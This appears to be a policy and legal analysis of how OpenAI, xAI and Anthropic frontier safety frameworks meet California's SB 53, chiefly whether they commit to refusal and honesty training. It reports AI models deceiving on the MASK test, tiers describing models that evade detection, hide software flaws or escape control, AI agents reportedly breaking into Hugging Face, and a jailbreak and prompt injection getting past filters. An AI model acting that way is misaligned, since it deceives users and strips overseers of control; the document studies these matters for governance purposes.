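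OpenAI's framework did not fully match the Act. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 the office had not announced a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no court has ruled on what the clause required.

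The office did investigate OpenAI over something else. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lawsuit followed in November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This does not rule out an argument based on SB 53, because unfair competition law can cover conduct that breaks other statutes. The remedies may help explain the choice, since the state wants court orders as well as money and SB 53 offers only money.

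### The framework of May 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and declared it the company's frontier AI framework under the Act. The document also serves as a public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. By July, Fortune was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026).

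The new document largely corrects the mismatch in definitions by adopting figures close to the Act's. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of capability for each except manipulation.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI divides the risk as follows.

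| Tier | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but not as well as experts; deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting | Underperforms slightly on a test when told to |
| 2 | Matches a human expert on long, complex work; can reliably escape detection by several kinds of test, including checks on its written reasoning | Hides flaws in software that expert reviewers miss |
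| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control | Gains resources and expands its abilities while people try to stop it |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The exception is hard to apply because none of the three tiers mentions self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework is clearer, defining a model as High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An exploratory tier is still part of the framework, and OpenAI would still have to publish any material change. But the label gives the company an easy answer if someone accuses it of misapplying a tier.

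Like the thresholds in clause (2), the tiers measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so safety training could succeed or fail without changing a model's tier. Tier 2 may also be hard to test for, since a model that reliably escapes detection by several kinds of test might escape the tier 2 test too. OpenAI partly allows for this, reporting that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

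The Preparedness Framework lists required safeguards beside the definition of each level. The largest change in the new document is that its tables omit these safeguards and contain only descriptions and examples. Tiers 2 and 3 for cybersecurity still closely follow the old definitions of High and Critical. The clause that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking has no counterpart in the new document, so a similar accusation would have much less basis.

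### Mitigations without a training method

The new framework's section on safety mitigations is two paragraphs long. OpenAI commits to using "appropriate" mitigations and tailoring them to a model's capability and how it releases the model. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level unless further measures reduce the risk enough.

The section then lists threat intelligence, classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations and consultation with experts as ways for OpenAI to find out whether it needs more mitigations. Most of these techniques operate after launch. A classifier that monitors conversations could also block some of those conversations, but the section does not commit OpenAI to blocking anything.

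No training method appears in this section or anywhere else in the document. OpenAI does not mention training a model to refuse, removing dangerous material from its data, or rewarding honest behavior. It does use the word "training" in other contexts, such as when it promises to protect its training data from theft and to give its staff regular training. It also lists post-training, the further training after a model's main run, as an example of a change that could require an updated report under EU rules.

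In practice, OpenAI relies on safety training, which it put first among its cybersecurity safeguards in the February system card. The company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with legitimate security work, to hold back the most dangerous details on riskier requests, and to refuse or redirect requests for help with malware or stolen passwords.

OpenAI also used training to correct a known fault. Its coding models were more likely to destroy data when a user had edited the files the models were working on. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had another model play the user and make conflicting edits, and rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving those edits alone.

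Testing of the same release showed why a developer would not want to rely on filters alone. In about 10 hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards, which included a filter on questions and answers. The technique needed only one message and worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layered, and refusal training is one of the layers, but the May framework would not require OpenAI to keep that training or to tell anyone if it stopped using it.

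The transparency reports required by the Act might not reveal the change either. For each new model, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. Because the May framework doesn't require safety training, OpenAI could cover all of this without mentioning such training.

The document contains promises that OpenAI could break. The company commits to evaluating models before deploying them, recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and reassessing the framework at least every 12 months. The written justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which could give an investigator something specific to check. OpenAI also promises a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU's Code of Practice, but it makes no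 equivalent promise for California.

### "Continued development"

One sentence in the mitigation section does concern models still in development. OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the residual risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that if the risk is too high, OpenAI will withhold approval and training will have to stop.

The text gives this inference little support. The sentence does imply that someone at OpenAI approves further development, but it does not promise that OpenAI will halt a training run. In the preceding paragraph, OpenAI states only that it will hold back deployment when the risk is too high, until it has added mitigations. It does not commit to assessing a model during training either, writing only that risk assessment "may" take place during development. The assessment and mitigation processes apply to models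 that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI also decides what level of risk is acceptable and gives no figure for it.

OpenAI has made such a promise elsewhere. Its Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The new framework omits this rule, which even so would only pause development and would not govern how OpenAI trained the model afterward.

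The omission soon mattered. After the July break-in, several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By then, the promise to halt was in the voluntary document, not the one OpenAI had designated under the Act.

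OpenAI names only the new document as its framework under California law, so the case for treating the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt as part of that framework is weak. A lawyer could still argue that the two documents belong together, because OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment.

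The ban on false statements still applies to anything OpenAI says about the older policy. If OpenAI announced that it had halted work on a dangerous model when it had not, that would be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, whichever document contained the promise to halt.

### Whether the penalties encourage vague promises

Critics of this kind of law argue that punishing companies for breaking their promises leads them to make vaguer ones. OpenAI's two documents fit that argument. A specific requirement exposed the company to an accusation in February, and the framework it issued in May does not include that requirement. Gallagher predicts that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest, and considers the penalties too small to prevent this. A $1 million fine is about 0.00014% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites for OpenAI.

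The order of events does not prove a motive. The May document also had to satisfy the EU's Code, and OpenAI presented it as a response to new laws in general. But the incentive was clear to companies even before the February accusation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate and thinner compliance document just before SB 53 took effect.

A vague framework carries its own legal risks, because the Act also penalizes a company that fails to publish a compliant document. Clause (3) requires OpenAI to describe how it applies mitigations based on its threshold assessments. OpenAI attaches no mitigations to its tiers, and its mitigation section promises only "appropriate" ones. The Attorney General could argue that readers can't tell from this what OpenAI does differently when a model moves from tier 1 to tier 2. The Act's findings would support that argument, because the Legislature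 complained there that some companies' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" and called for standardized and objective reporting.

OpenAI would answer that it has described an approach. It assigns a tier, estimates the residual risk, adds measures until that risk is acceptable, and does not deploy the model if the risk remains too high. Since the Act requires only a description of how a company approaches mitigation, OpenAI probably has the better argument. Even if it lost, it could correct the document by naming a filter for each tier, without writing about training.

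A vaguer framework would also not protect OpenAI from the public nuisance claim in the November lawsuit, because that claim concerns danger to the public and does not depend on what OpenAI promised. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading people with assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. Those allegations give a cautious lawyer a new reason to advise saying less.

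Companies also have less need to be vague than the critics' argument suggests. If a company fears giving away trade secrets or helping attackers, the Act lets it write a specific commitment and redact part of the published version. It must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. A company can also amend its framework if a commitment no longer suits it. OpenAI could have added its condition about autonomy before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as the Midas Project argued it should have. It would have had to explain the change publicly but would have faced no penalty. But a company can also withdraw a specific promise shortly before it would have to keep it.

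Gallagher also reports an opposing view from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the Act's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best ones. This is a good reason not to write a training method into the statute, but a much weaker reason to let a company leave its current method out of its framework, since a company that had to disclose its method could still choose which one to use. As the law stands, OpenAI would get no credit for promising refusal training for every tier 2 model, and it could be fined for breaking that promise.

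## xAI: training promises, two numerical limits and their removal

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 leaves out safety training, but xAI's first framework under the Act included it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, issued the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025) on December 30, 2025, two days before the Act took effect. In it, xAI said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and to be honest, and it set two numerical limits for releasing a model. On June 30, 2026, xAI replaced this framework with one that keeps much of the language about training but drops both numerical limits.

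### The December promises

xAI called refusal its most basic safeguard against misuse. It trains its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. It also gives them this policy in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation, and it filters questions and answers about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. For cyberattacks, xAI wrote that it was currently relying on the refusal policy.

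xAI wrote that, to reduce the risk of losing control of its models, it trains them to be honest and to obey an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions in case they conflict. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) ranks the company's safety policy above the rest of the system prompt, and the system prompt above a user's message.

If xAI had released a frontier model in the spring of 2026 without any refusal training, it would have contradicted its framework. But the framework doesn't specify how much training a model gets, what examples xAI uses or how well the training has to work, so minimal training would arguably have complied. xAI also reserved the right to change its approach "in order to make additional improvements". It would struggle to use that exception if it dropped the training purely to save money, but it could easily present the change as an improvement, for instance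 because the model refused fewer innocent questions.

xAI (2025) made these promises and set both limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, before the legislature passed SB 53. In the December version, xAI declared that the framework complied with the Act and replaced its own definition of catastrophic risk, which had started at 100 deaths, with the Act's. The Act's main effect on xAI was to make a voluntary policy enforceable by the state.

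### What "fewer than 1 in 20" allows

The first limit concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to build a private test containing both harmless and restricted questions. xAI would accept the risk of releasing a system that answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

Even if a system answers few restricted questions, a persistent user can have a good chance of getting an answer. If the system answers 5% of them, a user who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). This assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same 5% chance of success.

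Real attempts are unlikely to fit that assumption. A system might always answer the same 50 questions out of 1,000 and never the other 950. Asking one question 20 times would then leave the user's chance at 5%. But a user who learns from each refusal and rewords the request could do better than 64%. One answer may also be of little use to someone building a weapon, yet the limit counts all answers equally, whether they contain textbook theory or a missing laboratory step.

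The limit applied to the whole system, so xAI could meet it with filters, training or both. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and almost no chemistry questions. If those questions resembled the ones used to measure compliance with the limit, xAI could have stopped training Grok 4.1 to refuse them and still met the limit.

The filter did worse when testers added a prompt injection, which is text designed to override a system's instructions, missing 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. With a 20% miss rate, the model itself would have to refuse more than three-quarters of the questions that got through to keep the overall rate below 5%, so refusal training would matter a great deal. xAI did not specify whether its limit covered questions asked this way.

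Outsiders could not tell whether xAI met the limit once it became enforceable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), issued in April under the December framework, reports that the company's filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge but gives no rate.

### What MASK measures

xAI's second limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that gives a wrong answer because it has the facts wrong is inaccurate. A model counts as lying only if it contradicts what it states when nobody is pressing it to lie.

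One example is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Testers ask the model about such a fact three times in neutral terms to establish its belief, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Separately, they give it a prompt that creates a reason to lie. Suppose the model consistently puts the poverty rate at about 11%, but writes 4% when someone asks for a press statement that makes the government look good. A separate judge model extracts the two figures, and a program compares them and records a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists other prompts that push a model to defend an earlier falsehood, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation.

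The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies. A model that lied on 499 of 1,000 questions, gave evasive answers to 400 and answered 101 honestly would therefore meet xAI's limit. A developer could also lower the rate by training a model to evade questions, without making it more truthful.

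The table shows the rates for Grok models up to April 2026. The figure for Grok 2 comes from Ren and colleagues, and those for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalog. The others come from xAI's model cards, starting with the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | March 2025 | 63% | No, but xAI had not yet set a limit |
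| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified MASK | Yes, in the one mode tested |

Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, exceeded the limit within a week of the limit's publication. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that few people would use it as a general assistant and that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that xAI did not directly acknowledge missing its own limit. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release had no consequences under the Act.

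xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly to blame for this result. The training had taught the model to answer every question that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited, and a request to write something false often shows no such intent. Training a model to refuse crimes can therefore make it less honest, so a promise of "safety training" does not reveal which behavior will improve.

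Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, a rate of 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the model's underlying rate could easily have been above 50%. The automated grading adds uncertainty, since it agreed with human labels on only 86.4% of the 150 examples that Ren and colleagues checked.

### Whether the MASK limit was worth having

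*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch's version of the same critique, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that writes a false press statement on request is doing roughly what the user wants, while the danger the Act defines is a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model could do well on MASK and still deceive its developer about something more important.

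Although clause (2) of the Act does not require it, the limit usefully measured what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be less honest (rank correlation of about −0.6). They concluded that the better scores probably came from design decisions and fine-tuning. A strict limit on dishonesty could therefore push a developer to improve its training.

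The 50% limit put little pressure on xAI, which did not have to respond to it through training. For Grok 4, xAI's main safeguard against deception was a system prompt instruction to be honest, which does not change the model's weights. By Grok 4.1, xAI reported that it was training for honesty and that this reduced lying, but it did not publish the model's rate of lying before that training. When the rate fell to 27% for Grok 4.20, xAI tentatively attributed the improvement to better instruction-following.

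xAI also offered Grok 4.20 in a multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together. It published no MASK rate for this mode because the test interfered with the instructions given to each copy. Since the December limit applied to "system deployment", an investigator could have asked how xAI knew that the multi-agent system met it. xAI could have answered that the underlying model had passed comfortably.

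In the December framework, xAI also wrote that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark. It could have used that sentence to defend a release like Grok Code Fast 1 after the Act took effect, even if the model had clearly failed the benchmark.

### The June 2026 version

xAI (2026) gave the new document the same title as the old one. The passages that bear on training and release changed as follows.

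| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trains models to decline harmful requests | Keeps this, but among safeguards for use "as appropriate"; adds training to refuse cyberattacks |
| Honesty | Trains models to be honest and obey an instruction hierarchy | Trains against deception and sycophancy; omits the hierarchy |
| Biology and chemistry limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | No number |
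| Dishonesty limit | Below 1 in 2 on MASK | No number |
| Internal use | Reviews risks such as evading oversight before extensive use | May reassess if building the model into xAI's systems materially raises the risk |
| Decision to go ahead | Balances various factors when deploying | Proceeds with development, release or use only if risks are acceptable |

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The new version is stronger on cyberattacks, because it adds filters and monitoring to refusal training. It is much weaker on thresholds, because xAI refers to "risk tiers", thresholds and safety margins without setting out any of them. Clause (2) of the Act requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, so the Attorney General would have a better case against this document than against OpenAI's, which at least describes its tiers.

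Much of the new wording follows the EU's Code of Practice. In two footnotes, xAI credits the Code's safety and security chapter for the term "harmful manipulation" and for its choice of four main risks, which match the four in OpenAI's May framework. The rule about going ahead has no footnote, but it also uses European terms, referring to "systemic risks" and to making a model available "on the market", where SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" and "deploy".

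xAI also wrote that it manages risk, "as appropriate", throughout a model's lifecycle, including the phases of training. This resembles the European Commission guidance that METR cites in its template. SB 53 does not require assessment during training, but a commitment that xAI adopted for Europe could become enforceable in California.

That holds only if the June document is xAI's framework under the Act, and xAI does not mention the Act in it. If the document were only for European regulators, the December version and its two limits would still apply in California. This is unlikely, because the two documents share a title and xAI cited the June one in August as its current framework.

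### What would break the new promises

xAI wrote that its practice on loss of control "centers around" scalable model oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, and testing AI agents in closed environments. It did not define "scalable model oversight". If xAI meant scalable oversight in the research sense, it committed to difficult and expensive training work. But a company could also use the phrase for software that monitors large numbers of conversations after release.

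xAI already does something that might qualify. For Grok 4.20, it used a language model to judge how serious a bad behavior was and then reduced the reward for attempts that showed it. That is AI-assisted supervision during training, although it is much simpler than debate or recursive reward modeling, and xAI published no evidence that the judge could catch a deception people would miss. To show a breach, the Attorney General would probably have to prove that xAI did almost no work of this kind. Releasing a frontier model without any training against deception would be a clearer breach, but xAI promises no minimum amount and no result.

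xAI promises to go ahead with developing a model only if it decides that the risks are acceptable, whereas OpenAI commits only to withholding deployment. xAI would break this promise if it continued training a model after deciding that the risks were unacceptable, or without ever deciding. But xAI alone decides what is acceptable, and without a published numerical limit, nobody outside the company can show that it decided wrongly. xAI also describes the evaluations as a precondition for public release, so it is unclear whether it has to decide while a model is still in training.

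xAI lists three measures that it may take to keep risks acceptable: offering some features only to trusted customers, varying features by type of user, and assessing the risks again. None of them involves changing how it trains the model.

The promises about procedure are easier to enforce. xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and to documenting the results. An investigator could ask for those records, and their absence would be evidence of a breach.

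### Results after the limits disappeared

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), eight days after the new framework took effect. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), it reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a version of the test that it called MASK-Rectified. This version no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since writing dialogue for a dishonest character deceives nobody. But xAI did not publish a rate under the old grading, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 27% came from the model and how much from the new rules.

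Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology questions and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry questions, so it would have met the old limit of 5% if the tests are comparable. Grok 4.6 refused all of them in August, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), and its dishonesty rate on MASK-Rectified was 1.9%. These results give no sign that xAI dropped the limits to release a model that would have failed them, but its future models no longer have to meet them. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI described the dishonesty rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

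xAI also wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that can serve both research and weapons. It cited the June framework as the source of those thresholds, but that framework contains none. The model scored 67.4% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, about three times the 22.1% that xAI had earlier given for human experts. xAI may keep thresholds in an internal document, but readers cannot check the claim or see why such a score falls below them.

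### The missing justification

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act does not define a material modification, but removing the only two numerical conditions for releasing a model would almost certainly be one.

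If the deadline is counted from June 30, xAI had to publish its justification by July 30. The new framework contains neither a justification nor a list of changes. xAI wrote only that its approach may change as it gains experience, which does not explain why it removed either limit. xAI does not appear to have published a separate explanation. If it posted one somewhere obscure, it would still have to show that it had published it "clearly and conspicuously". If it published none, it could face a penalty for that omission alone, even though the Act allowed it to drop the limits.

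xAI could have written a plausible justification. It could have argued that MASK was a poor measure of catastrophic risk, as its critics had, or that it wanted one document for California and Europe. The Act sets no standard for how good the reasons must be and gives nobody the power to reject them. It also does not make a company wait for the public to see a change before relying on it. Grok 4.5 was on the market 22 days before the justification was due.

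### A fuller account under another law

The December document describes training most concretely after the framework, in xAI's data disclosure under AB 2013, a separate California law on documenting training data.

xAI described safety training in a few general phrases in the framework itself, but in the disclosure it named its methods as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with scores from people, automatic checks and other models. It also listed its data sources, put the amount of data at trillions to tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of text), and gave the month it began training each model, such as around May 2025 for Grok 4.1.

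AB 2013 does not fill the gap in SB 53 because it concerns data, not safety. xAI did not say in its AB 2013 disclosure which methods it used to make models refuse requests or answer honestly. The disclosure has its own heading and legal basis, so xAI's duty to follow its framework probably does not cover it. If xAI stopped using human feedback, it might have to update the disclosure, but it would not have broken a promise under SB 53.

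xAI gave its best public account of safety training in the Grok 4.20 card. It first fine-tuned the model on examples that reasoned through the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to sharpen the line between them. The Act did not require this detail. In the Grok 4.5 card three months later, xAI covered refusal training in one sentence and no longer mentioned penalizing deception during training.

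## Anthropic: a compliance framework beside a voluntary policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two documents on catastrophic risk. It published the Frontier Compliance Framework, its framework under SB 53, on December 19, 2025. No other major AI company had yet detailed how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The other document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. In its December announcement, Anthropic called this its "voluntary safety policy" and said it would reflect the company's view of best practice, even where that went beyond legal requirements or differed from them. OpenAI adopted a similar pair of documents five months later.

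The split matters for training because the voluntary policy contains detailed statements about alignment and about when Anthropic would delay building a model.

### The compliance framework

The compliance framework first covered three kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. It now also covers harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic uses tiers to evaluate what its models can do in each category, and explains its approach to mitigations, protecting model weights and responding to incidents.

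Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies change their safety documents, reproduces the framework's changelog:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 19, 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | March 2, 2026 | Revised the tiers in all four risk categories; introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | June 8, 2026 | Revised the tier for automated AI research and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
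| 2 | July 24, 2026 | Revised the automated-research tier again, to match the Responsible Scaling Policy |

The last entry shows how the voluntary policy can shape the binding document. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, a model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if models normally became 9 times better in a year by some overall measure, they would become 81 times better (9 × 9).

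In July, Anthropic added that the second test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic then revised the compliance framework's tier to match. Like OpenAI's tiers, this one concerns what models can do, not how Anthropic trained them.

Neither Anthropic's public summaries of the compliance framework nor any of the changelog entries mention a training method. The summaries refer only to an "approach to mitigations", which is close to the wording of clause (3). The full text may still discuss refusal or honesty training, since summaries leave things out. But if it mentions training only as an option, as Alder's lawyer did in the earlier example, it does not commit Anthropic to a method.

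Zhu quotes a passage on security that suggests how general the commitments can be. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed in its voluntary policy to developing plans for security audits, which it expected to include sampling-based checks and independent tests by renowned experts. It then removed that text from the policy, and Zhu found its counterpart in the compliance framework: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." The state can enforce this version, but it no longer describes the kind of audit or the testers' qualifications. A statement about safety training in the same style would require Anthropic to do some, but would not specify the method or the amount.

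In the framework, Anthropic commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. That is more than xAI provided when it removed its two numerical limits. However, Zhu reports that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. In the March entry, Anthropic says it revised the tiers to "better align" with its evolving threat models and assessments, but does not say whether they became stricter or looser.

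### What the voluntary policy adds

The Responsible Scaling Policy is narrower than the compliance framework in the risks it covers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the February rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. The current policy sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

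For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It also promises access controls, attempts to break its own safeguards, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security measures. None of these promises requires Anthropic to train the model to refuse.

The policy comes closer to addressing training in its plans for automated research. Anthropic says it will keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for problems. These include training processes or data that conflict with its constitution, a public document describing the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. The plan therefore includes both a standard for training and a way to check it. But Anthropic writes the constitution, and Williams and Freund think the company commits only to pursuing the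 relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes Roadmap goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments".

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry also address training. At the automated-research threshold, a developer should make a strong argument either that its training has not given its models dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident, or that the models are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own. A developer could rely on monitoring and restrictions to make the second argument. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

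The firmest promise concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic says it will publish every three to six months. For each model covered, a report must describe the mitigations in place for security, deployment and alignment, and discuss how well they work. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must then either keep its practices in line with the mitigations it describes or report noteworthy changes.

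That last rule would expose the kind of change the invented company Birch made when it quietly stopped refusal training. If Anthropic described its honesty training in a Risk Report and then ended the training, the policy would require it to disclose the change, provided the change was noteworthy. SB 53 would not require this disclosure if the compliance framework did not mention the training.

Anthropic may redact details of its training methods to protect its intellectual property, but it must disclose that it has made each redaction. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Williams and Freund conclude that, without wider outside review, Anthropic is "grading its own homework", although they consider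 the reports a real gain in transparency.

Unless the compliance framework repeats these promises, Anthropic could stop publishing Risk Reports without breaching its duty to follow its framework. The state would still receive some related information, because the Act requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the voluntary policy's main procedures. ARI notes that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the law does not require a similar review of the binding framework.

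### The promise to pause training

When SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's voluntary policy still directly limited training. The company promised to monitor a model's abilities during pre-training. If they matched or exceeded those of a model that required its ASL-3 security standard, a specified level of protection against theft, the company would pause training until that protection was in place.

Anthropic removed this promise on February 24, 2026. It now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safety measures. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

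Anthropic's reason for the change is that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument, but they worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

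Making the old policy Anthropic's framework under SB 53 would probably not have stopped the company from dropping its promise to pause training. Anthropic could still have amended the framework by publishing a justification, and it did publish a long explanation when it changed the policy. If it had kept training a model while the promise still required it to stop, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty under SB 53. But the promise governed only when training could continue, and it left the choice of training data and rewards to Anthropic.

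### The argument over two documents

In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon safety commitments as competition grew. But Anthropic had left its own best-known commitments out of the document that the Act makes enforceable.

Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers most severe and address other legal obligations separately. In that policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to dangers such as existential threats, while the Act's definition also covers much smaller disasters. A separate policy can also include ambitious goals that a company might miss. If missing a Roadmap goal could lead to a fine, Anthropic would have a reason to choose easier goals.

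A GovAI researcher disagreed in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), writing that the separation was not "necessary" and tentatively welcoming Google's decision to keep a single document. The post cites an earlier GovAI article for this view and does not restate the reasons.

The record since December offers some support for that view. According to Zhu, when Anthropic moved its security-audit commitment out of the voluntary policy, it did not connect the removal to the compliance framework. Someone following only the policy would have seen the commitment disappear. Anthropic also revised how it applies the automated-research threshold in the voluntary policy on April 2, but did not revise the corresponding tier in the compliance framework until June 8.

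A single document could still separate duties from goals. Anthropic's voluntary policy already distinguishes commitments, Roadmap goals and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic could designate the whole policy as its SB 53 framework and keep those labels, since complying with a stated goal would mean pursuing it, not necessarily achieving it. The drawback for Anthropic is that its firmer promises, such as publishing Risk Reports, would become enforceable. Some companies might respond by removing such promises, so merging the two documents would not necessarily give the public stronger ones.

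### False statements about the voluntary policy

The Act's ban on false statements still applies to what Anthropic says in its voluntary policy, as it does to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that it had trained a model against deception when it had not, it could face a penalty.

If Anthropic promised to publish a report in six months, honestly planned to do so, and then did not, its original statement would not become false. But it could break the law by later claiming that it had published every report on time, if that claim was materially misleading about its management of catastrophic risk. A promise it never intended to keep might be misleading from the start.

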